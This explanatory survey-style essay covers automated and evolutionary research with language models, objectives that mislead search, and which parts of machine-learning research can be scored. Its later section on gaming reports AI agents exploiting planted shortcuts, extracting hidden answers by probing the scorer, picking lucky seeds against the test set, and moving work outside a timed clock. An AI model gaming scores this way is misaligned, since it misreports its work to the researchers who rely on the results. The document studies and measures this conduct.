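Smith, an independent researcher, tested whether an agent gains anything by working like a scientist. The task was to find the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The agent had to state a hypothesis, predict the score, write the code, run it and explain any difference from the prediction. If it got stuck, a second agent proposed a new way to look at the problem.

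The system seemed to work. It used about 2,100 agent runs and 229 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) to produce a program called DALE. On 132 datasets, DALE scored 0.842 on average, against 0.803 for STREME, a widely used tool. The score measures how well the patterns separate real binding regions from decoys, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DALE also ran 11 times as fast as STREME.

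Smith then compared ten versions of the loop, each with 15 rounds per run, with the best of 15 fresh attempts by the same model. A fresh attempt starts from the same kind of prompt but without any earlier results. Seven of the ten loops failed to beat the best fresh attempt. The full scientific method scored 0.794 after 15 rounds, while the best of 15 fresh attempts had an expected score of about 0.846. The full method also used 111 million tokens per run, compared with about 15 million for the fresh attempts.

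The simplest loop scored highest, at 0.890. Its prompt contained only the problem, the required format, the starting program and the latest attempt. But the loops were scored on a small set of artificial data. On real data that the agents had not trained on, neither loop had a meaningful advantage. The best program from the simple loop scored 0.874, the best from the full method 0.877 and the best fresh attempt 0.876.

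The predictions didn't help either. In the versions that required them, the actual score fell within the agent's predicted range only 32–61% of the time. When it fell outside, the agent had usually been too optimistic. The predictions also didn't become more accurate during a run.

This is strong evidence against elaborate research procedures on this task, but Smith tested only one model, GLM-4.7, on one problem, and 15 rounds is a short search. He also found that, among otherwise similar loops without the scientific steps, the one given detailed results for each dataset did better than the one given only a total score.

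### Counting tokens instead of proposals

Fresh attempts also use far fewer tokens than evolutionary proposals, but researchers normally compare methods by giving each the same number of candidate programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony et al., October 2026) showed that this favors evolution. An evolutionary prompt has to include the current program and some earlier ones, so each proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens on average, depending on the task and method. A fresh attempt needs only the problem description and used 4,000 to 6,000. One evolutionary proposal therefore used about as many tokens as six fresh attempts, so in the *c*/*p* model it has to be about six times as likely to succeed to be worth using.

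They analyzed 600 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, covering five tasks and three evolutionary systems: EvoX, OpenEvolve (an open version of AlphaEvolve) and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search during a run. The table shows the best evolved score divided by the best score from fresh attempts that used the same number of tokens.

| Task | OpenEvolve | EvoX | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.23 |
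| Sending data between cloud regions | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Packing circles in a square | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Scheduling language-model servers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Evolution had a large advantage only on the Heilbronn problem, where a good arrangement can be improved repeatedly. The problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. On the other tasks, a fresh program was usually almost as good. Oved and colleagues checked the programs and found that AdaEvolve's winning program for scheduling transactions had scheduled only three of the 300. Before that check, AdaEvolve had seemed five times as good as fresh attempts at the task.

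A 4% advantage over fresh attempts is large in this field, where researchers compete over hundredths of a percent. On circle packing, for example, EvoX reports 2.636 for its own method, compared with 2.635 for AlphaEvolve and a human record of 2.634. The budget also favored the fresh attempts, because they had nearly stopped improving by the end while the evolved programs were still getting better.

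Token counts also leave out the compute needed to test each candidate. If each trial takes five minutes on an H100, as in GEAR, six fresh attempts need half an hour of GPU time and one evolutionary proposal needs five minutes. Building on earlier results becomes more attractive as trials take more compute, so the token-based comparison can't settle how agents should run machine-learning experiments.

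These findings don't bring back the old limit, because the fresh attempts in both studies also came from a language model. Those attempts did well because the model often writes a good program on the first try. Much of the success that people credit to evolution seems to come from the model.

### Does the model only recombine what people wrote?

If the model supplies most of the value, the search may be limited by what the model already contains. Smith concludes that "no process reliably exceeded what its prior contained", where the prior is roughly the range of programs the model would write without feedback. He describes this as mining rather than building. On this view, research automation could exhaust the useful combinations of existing ideas and then stall, much as AM ran out of things to do with its starting heuristics.

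Much evidence fits this view. DALE combines two well-known techniques with new ways of choosing and ranking patterns. In *Agentic Architect*, Kypriotis, Moiras and colleagues (2026) evolved parts of computer processors and found that the search tended to combine established mechanisms.

Language models can also be repetitive. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *TurboEvolve* that separate calls with similar prompts can return near-duplicate programs, because no call has access to what the others wrote. In GEAR-Prompt, where the agent chose which programs to combine, 28 of its 29 crossovers used the same pair. The *c*/*p* formula assumes independent trials, but ten near-copies of one idea are worth little more than one trial.

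Repetition is partly an engineering problem, though. The two versions of GEAR with a controller that penalized repeated pairs used 35 and 33 different pairs. About 70% of their crossovers entered the population, compared with 14% in GEAR-Prompt. TurboEvolve requests several distinct programs in one call and increases the number when the search stops improving. This can also save money. If a prompt takes 20,000 tokens and each program 2,000, five separate calls use 110,000 tokens, while one call that returns five programs uses about 30,000.

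Recombining known techniques is also much less limiting than it sounds. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four techniques out of a thousand, and people have tried very few of them. Kypriotis and colleagues evolved a prefetcher, which guesses what data a processor will need next. It made processors up to 6.7% faster than the best published design the team tested. Another search started from the simple rule of discarding whatever data the processor has gone longest without using. It arrived at a rule based on how much waiting the processor would avoid by keeping each item, which beat the strongest published alternative by up to 1.7%. The evolved designs kept their advantage on programs not used in the search.

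The new mathematical results are even harder to reconcile with a strong version of the objection. Nobody had written down a 512-point cap set in eight dimensions or a way to multiply those matrices with 48 multiplications, so the model could not have copied them. The programs behind them may have combined known techniques, but so does most human mathematics. An objection that allows for results like these gives little reason to expect a stall.

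We can test the narrower claim that feedback never takes a search beyond the best of many fresh attempts. The Heilbronn results count against it, at least within the budgets that Oved and colleagues tried, and so do some of Smith's own results. On the artificial data, the best of about 200 fresh attempts scored 0.869, while one run of the simplest feedback loop reached 0.999. The gain didn't carry over to the real task because the artificial data had stopped being a good guide to it, which is a problem with the score rather than with the model's ability to propose something new.

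## Objectives that misled evolutionary search

Decades before Smith, researchers who evolved programs, robots and circuits had run into similarly misleading scores. Some scores rewarded steps that led away from the goal, and others gave the maximum to candidates that nobody wanted. When the researchers set no goal, their populations had no lasting pressure to become more complex.

### The maze

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem deceptive if a reasonable search that follows a score measuring progress toward the goal won't reach it in a reasonable time. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull. To get out, you first have to push your fingers together, but a score that measured the distance between them would reward pulling.

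They tested this with a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot using sensors that detected nearby walls and the rough direction of the exit. An evolutionary method called NEAT produced the networks, adding neurons and connections over time. In the ordinary version, a network's fitness was a constant minus the robot's straight-line distance from the exit when time ran out. A robot stuck in a dead end beside the exit therefore scored well, even though it had to backtrack a long way to make progress.

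The alternative, novelty search, ignored the exit when choosing parents. It rewarded a robot for finishing where no robot had finished before. The novelty of a robot *x* was

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × the sum of the distances from *x* to its *k* nearest neighbours,

where the neighbours were the finishing points of robots in the current population and in an archive of earlier novel ones. The run ended when a robot happened to finish within five units of the exit. As a control, a third version chose parents at random.

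| Parents chosen by | Medium maze solved (40 runs) | Hard maze solved (40 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Chance | 21 | 4 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, while search that rewarded closeness to the goal needed 56,334. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness did no better than chance.

Lehman and Stanley designed these mazes to be deceptive, and a better score, such as distance along the corridors, would have solved the problem because it never rewards a dead end. But writing that score requires already knowing the route, and in research nobody does. Novelty search also did better on a task they had not designed to be deceptive, teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Its robots travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for robots selected for distance. Walking needs a rhythm,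 but an early robot that swings its legs in rhythm usually falls over, so selecting for distance tends to discard it.

Novelty search has limits too. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, it succeeded in only five runs out of 100, and rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in two. A robot could now be novel just by wandering into empty space in a slightly different direction. Results also depend on how researchers measure difference. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, robots in separate corridors looked the same, and novelty search solved the enclosed maze in 11 runs out of 40, but recording 200 positions along each robot's path did no harm.

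Searching for programs is probably more like searching the open maze, since there are endless ways for a program to give a new wrong answer. Novelty search also doesn't reward refining a solution once it finds one, so Lehman and Stanley suggest rewarding novelty and performance together.

### What the score left out

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a search that satisfied its scoring function in an unexpected way. Thompson used a chip that software could rewire, and wanted a circuit that gave one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured 100 cells. The cells reacted within nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeated, and the circuit had no clock.

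Every candidate ran on the real chip for about five seconds. With 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations, the experiment took two to three weeks, and the final circuit appeared to work perfectly. Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and some of those had no connected path to the output. These unconnected cells probably acted through the power supply or electromagnetic effects on their neighbours. The circuit worked over the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but began to make errors at 43°C and at 23.5°C.

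Later accounts have exaggerated this result. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) says that the circuit exploited manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip. Thompson suspected this, but the 1996 test only moved the final population to another part of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit did depend on the silicon it evolved on, but evolution did not have to start again when it was moved.

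An engineer would want a design that works on any chip of that type, but the score measured performance on only one chip in one room. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that the score would reflect this requirement.

Other objectives had cruder gaps. Lehman, Clune and colleagues describe a test of GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving them and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. One faulty program was supposed to sort numbers. The tests checked whether its output was in order, but not whether it contained the same items as the input, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted.

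Charles Ofria, who worked with Lenski on the EQU experiment, wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria randomized the inputs, but the programs then evolved to perform speed-raising tasks only some of the time, so some of the faster mutants passed the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking speeds along each line of descent in the main environment.

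We can't estimate from these stories how often scores fail, because the collection includes only the best of 90 submissions. In both cases, people fixed the fault once they noticed it. Eurisko's credit-claiming heuristic was the same kind of failure, and so is the gaming of scores by AI agents today.

### Passing the examples

Overfitting is harder to notice. A program overfits when it gets the given examples right for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. The spreadsheet program that identified picture links by counting slashes did this. In the extreme case, the program stores the expected answers.

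Adding up the errors on all the examples can make this worse. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Gradient Lexicase Selection* explains that a total lets a candidate make up for larger errors on some examples with smaller errors on others, and the smaller errors may only reflect overfitting. The search can then get stuck on a compromise that generalizes poorly.

*Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection* (Helmuth, Spector and Matheson, 2014) addresses problems where a solution must do as well as possible on every test case, as most ordinary programs must. Lexicase selection chooses each parent by filtering the candidates through one test case at a time, without adding up their errors. It puts the cases in a random order for each choice and keeps only the candidates with the lowest error on the first case. It then filters the survivors by the second case, and so on until one candidate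 is left or the cases run out. If several candidates are left after the last case, it picks one at random.

Suppose three programs process text, and the first two test cases use short strings and the last two use long ones.

| Program | Errors on the four cases | Total error | Chance of selection by lexicase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 20 | 1/2 |
| C | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 20 | 1/2 |

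Program A has the best total but gets nothing right. Lexicase selection picks B whenever a short string comes first and C whenever a long one does, so the search keeps both the program that solves the short strings and the one that solves the long strings. *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search* (2019) notes that such specialists often have poor totals, so ranking candidates by total would tend to lose them.

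This helped genetic programming solve more of the beginners' exercises, but it only partly prevents overfitting. A program that had stored all the expected answers would pass every filter. Detecting such a program requires examples that the search has never used, such as the 2,000 further tests that Hernandez and colleagues ran on each evolved program.

### Worlds without a goal

One response to the trouble goals cause is to set none. Biological evolution has no target, and in the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray tried to reproduce its creativity in a computer. Ray (1991), *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes Tierra, a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions, whose creatures are programs that copy themselves. The programs compete for memory and processor time, and random errors alter them. When memory fills up, the system removes the oldest and most error-prone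 programs first. Tierra has no fitness function apart from survival and reproduction.

Ray started Tierra with one hand-written program of 80 instructions. Parasites usually appeared within a few million executed instructions. One kind arose from a single changed bit, which made a creature treat the middle of its code as the end. Its offspring had 45 instructions and no copying routine, but they could reproduce by running a neighbour's. Creatures that resisted these parasites evolved next, then parasites that overcame the resistance, and then creatures that took over a parasite's processor to copy themselves.

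Ray hoped for growth in diversity and complexity like that of the Cambrian explosion, when many animal groups appeared, but acknowledged that Tierra fell far short of it. To find out whether such worlds keep producing adaptations, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, gave every genotype (each distinct program) a counter that rose by one for each time step it survived. A useful genotype should last, so high counts suggest adaptation. Some genotypes last by luck, so Bedau and his colleagues also ran a "neutral shadow" of each world, in which births and deaths happened at the same moments but parents and victims were chosen at random. They treated only counts above the shadow's level as signs of adaptation.

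Total activity is the number of genotypes present multiplied by their average count. Bedau and colleagues distinguished worlds with no adaptive activity, those where it continues but stays within a limit, and those where total activity grows without limit. They tested Echo, a world designed by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. Echo had either no adaptive activity or a limited amount at every setting they tried. In the fossil record, where they counted families of organisms instead of genotypes, diversity and total activity both kept growing. They suspected that no artificial system then existing could match this, although they did not test Tierra or Avida in that paper.

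The comparison is rough because recent fossils are easier to find than old ones, which exaggerates the growth, and because the counters measure persistence rather than complexity. Other researchers later built toy models that passed the test without producing anything like the richness of life. So the test can show that a world has levelled off, but passing it doesn't prove that a world is open-ended.

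A likely reason for the levelling off is that complexity rarely helps creatures reproduce in these worlds. If every creature in Tierra gets the same slice of processor time, short programs copy themselves sooner and selection favours them. Ray could make the slices proportional to length, which removed the penalty for long programs but didn't give them an advantage. Parasites made defences useful for a time, but nothing ensured that a new opportunity would follow. The lack of an objective can't fully explain the levelling off, since life on Earth had none either. Bedau and colleagues concluded that Echo lacked some important feature of the biosphere, but they couldn't say which.

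Avida, the world that Lenski and colleagues used, let experimenters add the missing pressure. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program of 50 instructions. Fifteen did the copying, and the other 35 did nothing, leaving room for new code. Copying changed about one instruction in 400 and sometimes inserted or deleted one, and each run lasted about 16,000 generations of the original program. The only logic instruction was "nand", which returns 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise returns 1. Performing a function that needed at least *n* nand operations multiplied a program's processor time by 2*ⁿ*, so the simplest functions doubled it and EQU, which needs five, multiplied it by 32.

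EQU evolved only where simpler functions were also rewarded, and the populations without those smaller rewards tended to have shorter programs. To see what the smaller rewards had contributed, Lenski and colleagues traced one successful line of descent mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step, in a program of 60 instructions. Disabling any one of 35 of those instructions eliminated EQU, and 22 of the 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. Selection had therefore assembled and preserved most of the instructions EQU needed before EQU appeared.

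Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding the right steps toward the target. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, so a test of the theory should include them. That is a good answer for biology, but an engineer has to find those stages. In Avida, people chose which functions to reward, and functions harder than EQU earned no reward.

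### Correct at the goal, informative on the way

A score has to meet two conditions. First, the candidates with the best scores must be ones people want. Second, among the imperfect candidates a search can reach, those nearer to a solution must score higher often enough for the search to keep them. Closeness to the exit met the first condition but not the second, and the sorting tests did not meet the first.

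It can take several attempts to find a score that rewards small improvements but gives no credit to useless designs. When Thompson evolved a circuit to distinguish two tones, he first checked only whether its output was above or below a threshold. This gave no credit for small improvements, and the search failed. He later scored circuits by the difference between their average output voltages for the two tones, which did reward small improvements. But because of small measurement effects, circuits that merely passed their input to their output also earned some credit. The search got stuck on these circuits until Thompson adjusted the formula so that they scored zero.

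*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that scores become less informative as goals become more ambitious. Language models ease this problem by making several necessary changes at once. But they don't make an incorrect score safer, and a search with better proposals may well find a way to exploit the score sooner, such as returning an empty list.

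## Which parts of machine-learning research can be scored

Machine-learning research looks well suited to automated search because so much of it already produces a numerical score, although there is no score for whether a question was worth asking. The available scores differ in how long they take to obtain and how closely they match what the researcher wants to measure. Timing a program is quick and measures its speed directly. The loss of a small language model, which is its average error in predicting text, takes minutes or hours of training to obtain and is only a rough guide to how well a much larger model would perform.

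| Kind of work | What one score takes | How faithful the score is |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem in a formal language | A run of a proof checker | Exact for the theorem as stated |
| Speeding up fixed code | A timed run and correctness tests | Close, if the clock covers all the work |
| Lowering the loss in a small training run | Minutes to hours of training | Uncertain, because gains may not carry over to large models |
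| Improving a final large model | A full training run and many tests | Fairly close, though tests cover only some of its uses |
| Choosing a question | Often years | No agreed score exists |

Most science belongs near the bottom of this table. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a 2026 survey of public records of discoveries, points out that physicists, chemists and biologists typically judge one another on qualitative grounds. Where a field has a single number to improve, the answers are generally easy to check.

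### Proofs that a program can check

Every step of a formal proof is written out so that a small program can check that it follows from the earlier ones. A persuasive argument with a gap fails this check, and making a million attempts doesn't raise the chance that a flawed proof will pass. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, as with any specification.

A 2026 result shows how much is possible when an answer can be checked exactly. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about polynomial maps, which move each point of a space to a new point using formulas built from addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. According to *How much has discovery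 accelerated?*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable, a language model from Anthropic, found a counterexample in three or more dimensions.

Checking a counterexample takes only algebra. A computer expands the determinant to confirm that it is constant, then checks that the map sends two different points to the same point and so has no inverse. Nobody has to trust the model or know how many attempts failed first.

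But the checker gives no credit for a nearly correct proof unless someone has divided the theorem into smaller ones that it can check separately. It also doesn't measure how important a theorem is.

### Faster code and lower losses

Anthropic gives every model it releases the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3× in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

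The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how wasteful the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The human figure doesn't show how far a person could get in a week. But the comparison between models is fair because the task stayed the same, and random variation in timing can't explain a jump from 3x to 52x.

Agents have done less well, relative to people, at improving how a small model learns. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 unsupervised runs by 18 models in a contest to improve the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's values during training. The starting method scored 3,290 and the human record was 2,600 (lower is better). Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap, while the next-best model closed 53.6%. Fable 5's run lasted 8.7 days, and after one day it had closed only about 41%. That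 is real progress on a problem where people had already competed hard, but no model matched the human record.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a more open problem from AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

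(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered three quarters of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing and model use. The agents came up with the methods, designed the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. People chose the problem, wrote the scoring procedure and gave each agent a vague direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had.

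The comparison somewhat favors the agents, which spent more hours on the problem and could submit unlimited answers for scoring. The problem also suited them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the project, explains that the team chose the problem because it has a single objective measure of success. Both models were also small enough for a training run to take under two hours.

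The agents developed their methods on data about which chat replies people prefer, and the methods had mixed success elsewhere. On new data, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, while the second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. The team then tried one of the leading methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They tried only one method and applied it in a simple way, so the agents' ideas may yet work at that scale. But Wen and colleagues also found that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked with, and researchers can't detect that from a high score on a small proxy.

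### How many accepted ideas are real

Even a well-chosen score is noisy. Training the same network twice from different random starting values, or seeds, gives slightly different results, so a useless change will sometimes look like an improvement.

Suppose agents test 10,000 ideas, of which 1% are real improvements. All 100 real improvements pass the test, but because of noise, so do 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 ideas. Only 100 of the 595 accepted ideas, about 17%, are then real improvements. The share is this low even though the test rejects 95% of the useless ideas, because there are 99 useless ideas for every real improvement.

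Karpathy's agent accepted 20 of its 700 edits. If 1% of the 700 were real improvements and all of them passed, then seven of the 20 were real and 13 were noise. The actual share is unknown. We can't infer it from the 11% speed-up on a larger model, because the speed-up came from all 20 edits together and several may have done nothing.

The obvious remedy is to rerun the accepted ideas with new seeds. About 25 of the 495 false improvements would pass again, so 80% of the ideas that pass both times would be real improvements. This takes only 595 more trials, an increase of 6%. The table shows how much the result depends on the quality of the ideas tested.

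| Real ideas among those tested | Real share after one test | Real share after a second test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 29% |
| 1% | 17% | 80% |
| 10% | 69% | 98% |

Replication takes more runs when improvements are small, because a real improvement may otherwise fail the test. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the ratio of noise to improvement, so halving the improvement quadruples the runs. If an improvement is half the typical variation between runs, it takes about 32 runs of each version for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error. Improvements usually shrink as a search goes on, so the later ones need the most checking. Contests to train small models quickly can afford the extra runs. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, describes a set-up in which a new record has to pass a statistical threshold, to rule out agents that have merely found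 a lucky seed. Repeating a large training run 32 times would cost far more.

If the score is flawed, replication doesn't help, because a useless idea can pass every time for the same reason. The remedy is a held-out test, which uses data or tasks that played no part in the search. Someone has to create the test and keep it hidden, and it becomes less useful the more it is used. Wen and colleagues let their agents query the test score without limit, and acknowledge that this allowed the agents to tune against the test set. One agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

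*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites a research agent's code, as Eurisko once rewrote its own heuristics, and checks each rewrite carefully. The agent sees a public score while it works on a task, but AIDE² decides whether to keep a rewrite based on a private score on hidden data. In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the private score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749.

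By then the private grade had guided 99 choices, so it was no longer a fresh test. Srikanth and colleagues therefore used four more benchmarks, and the final agent matched or beat the human-designed one on all of them. They also wanted to know whether the improved agent was better at improving agents, which would make progress compound. They couldn't tell, because noise from both levels of the search added up and further runs cost too much.

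### Agents that game the score

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) uses three data-analysis tasks to measure how often research agents game their scores. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the public score but was useless on hidden data. In one, the same customers or devices appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a customer's usual value instead of predicting it. The hidden data contained only new customers.

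Across seven agents, 57.1% of runs gamed the score, with rates for individual agents ranging from 20.8% to 76.1%. An explicit warning against such shortcuts, given in half the runs, lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, and one model accounted for most of that drop. Most of the agents usually showed in their notes that they had recognized the problem.

These rates don't show how often agents game ordinary research, since the experimenters planted the shortcuts. In the half of the runs without a warning, the agents were also arguably following their instructions, which were to raise the public score, but this doesn't excuse the gaming in the runs with a warning.

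The agents in the weak-to-strong project found shortcuts that nobody had planted. On the mathematics data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding data, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some extracted hidden answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The team caught and disqualified these entries but had not predicted any of the shortcuts. Limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

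A disputed speed record shows that the same piece of work can contain both gaming and real progress. The contest is to train a network as fast as possible, using one A100 processor, to correctly classify 94% of the small images in the CIFAR-10 collection. An AI system from the company Hiverge held the record, at 1.98 seconds. Fulcrum's *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes five attempts by Claude Fable 5 to beat it. The timing program that the agent worked with measured an improvement of 22.0%. After people removed the gaming from its best attempt and ran the result 200 times, the improvement was 7.6%, for a time of 1.828 seconds.

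The useful idea that remained was to train on shrunken images first and full-sized ones later, which was common in other image contests but new to this one. The rest came from moving work to before the clock started, retrying until Fable got a faster machine, and letting the processor cool for a minute before each timed run. In its notes, Fable used the word "genuine" only for changes to the training itself, so it apparently distinguished these from the other changes. *How much has discovery accelerated?* lists the 1.828-second time as an unacknowledged claim.

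Gaming also happens outside contests. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR, an organization that tests AI models, reviewed runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

Studies agree less on whether gaming is getting worse. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend over time among coding agents, but could not rule out that gaming was moving to harder tasks. Gaming was far more common on problems with ambiguous instructions, though the study had only nine of those. As AIDE²'s search went on, the agents it produced gamed a separate set of tasks less often. Their rate fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-designed agent. The search did not select for this directly, but the hidden score may have been responsible, since exploiting public scores does not improve results on hidden data.

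Agents can also drift from the research question without cheating. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* describes how automated research loops tend to make small refinements to whatever they measure instead of testing the hypothesis behind the experiment. Its remedy is a record of each prediction and outcome that the agent can't edit later, even if a prediction fails. But someone still has to decide whether the hypothesis mattered.

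### Choosing the next step

Decisions about what to try next are harder to score because nobody sees what the rejected option would have led to. Anthropic tested models on such decisions using records of its researchers' work with Claude. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, gave the models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the session's outcome, judged whether the researcher's idea or the tested model's was better. Ideas from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time, compared with 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

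These figures are much higher than they would be for ordinary decisions because Anthropic chose moments when the human's choice was known to have turned out badly, so a sensible alternative had a good chance of looking better. The judge also knew the result of the human's choice, while the model's suggestion was never tested.

On a separate set of 127 moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If every decision belonged to one of these two groups, and researchers went astray in one decision out of ten, the model would win about 24% of the time overall. It would win half the time only if researchers went astray in more than two thirds of their decisions. The test therefore gives no evidence that models choose better than researchers in general. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models faced the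 same moments, but it amounts to only about 17 decisions.

Other researchers have used published results as an answer key. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of competing ideas from past papers to predict which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. On 45 difficult pairs, the model was right 64.4% of the time and beat a group of 25 experts. On unpublished ideas, it was right 63.6% of the time.

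In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model much smaller than GPT-5 to pick the better of two research ideas. It chose correctly in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. They left out pairs with nearly equal results, which would have been the hardest to call.

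Even modest judgment is valuable when most ideas are useless. Suppose a filter keeps 77% of real ideas and 23% of the rest. Of the 10,000 ideas in the earlier example, 2,354 would go on to a trial, and 77 of those would be real. After one test, about 40% of the accepted ideas would be real instead of 17%, with less than a quarter of the trials. However, the filter would also discard 23 real ideas.

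### Whether research judgment can be learned

Researchers call this kind of judgment "research taste". *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* divides it into strategic taste, which is choosing a goal, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to pursue it. The tests of next steps and pairs of ideas measure almost only tactical taste, since someone else had already set the goal.

Anthropic suggests that AI systems may lack taste only for a time and then acquire it, as they did the ability to explain jokes. It adds that breakthroughs arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. In its account of the weak-to-strong project, Anthropic also suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of taste.

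Running many trials worked in that project, where each trial took under two hours and gave a clear score. It works much less well when the score is noisy. If agents choose ideas poorly and have to test ten times as many to find the same number that work, the share of tested ideas that work falls from 1% to 0.1%. Only 2% of the ideas that pass the first test then actually work. Repeating the tests can recover most of the loss, but only where trials take little enough time and compute to repeat.

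The main argument against Anthropic's view is that taste has no good training signal. Language models learn reasoning by attempting many problems and receiving a reward for each correct answer. *Reinforcement learning agency and taste* describes the worry that as tasks get longer, the reward comes further from the decisions that led to it, so models learn less from each round of training. It cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero as a counterexample. That model was trained with only a simple rule-based reward, yet its reasoning grew from a few hundred tokens to about ten thousand and its mathematics scores rose.

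That is a good reply to the claim that models can't learn long chains of decisions from one final reward, but it is less convincing for research questions. Although the model's answers were long, a program could mark each one as soon as it was finished, so training could include a huge number of attempts. It may take years to find out whether a research direction was worthwhile, and a chapter of Patel's interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson puts the wait for some conceptual breakthroughs at a century.

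Past research can supply some of the missing signal. After training on old results, a small model judged pairs of ideas much more accurately than GPT-5, which suggests that taste can be taught, at least in part. The signal came from benchmarks that people had already chosen, though, and it covered only ideas good enough to publish. Better judgment reduces the number of experiments needed, but *You can't skip exploration* adds that even the best reasoner in the world would still have to run some to learn details that nobody knows yet.

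*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to scoring the choice of research direction. The researchers gave six language models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with papers that people published in 2026. By the study's measure, the proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The models often proposed working on the same problems as people, but seldom with the same concrete approaches. Producing up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap.

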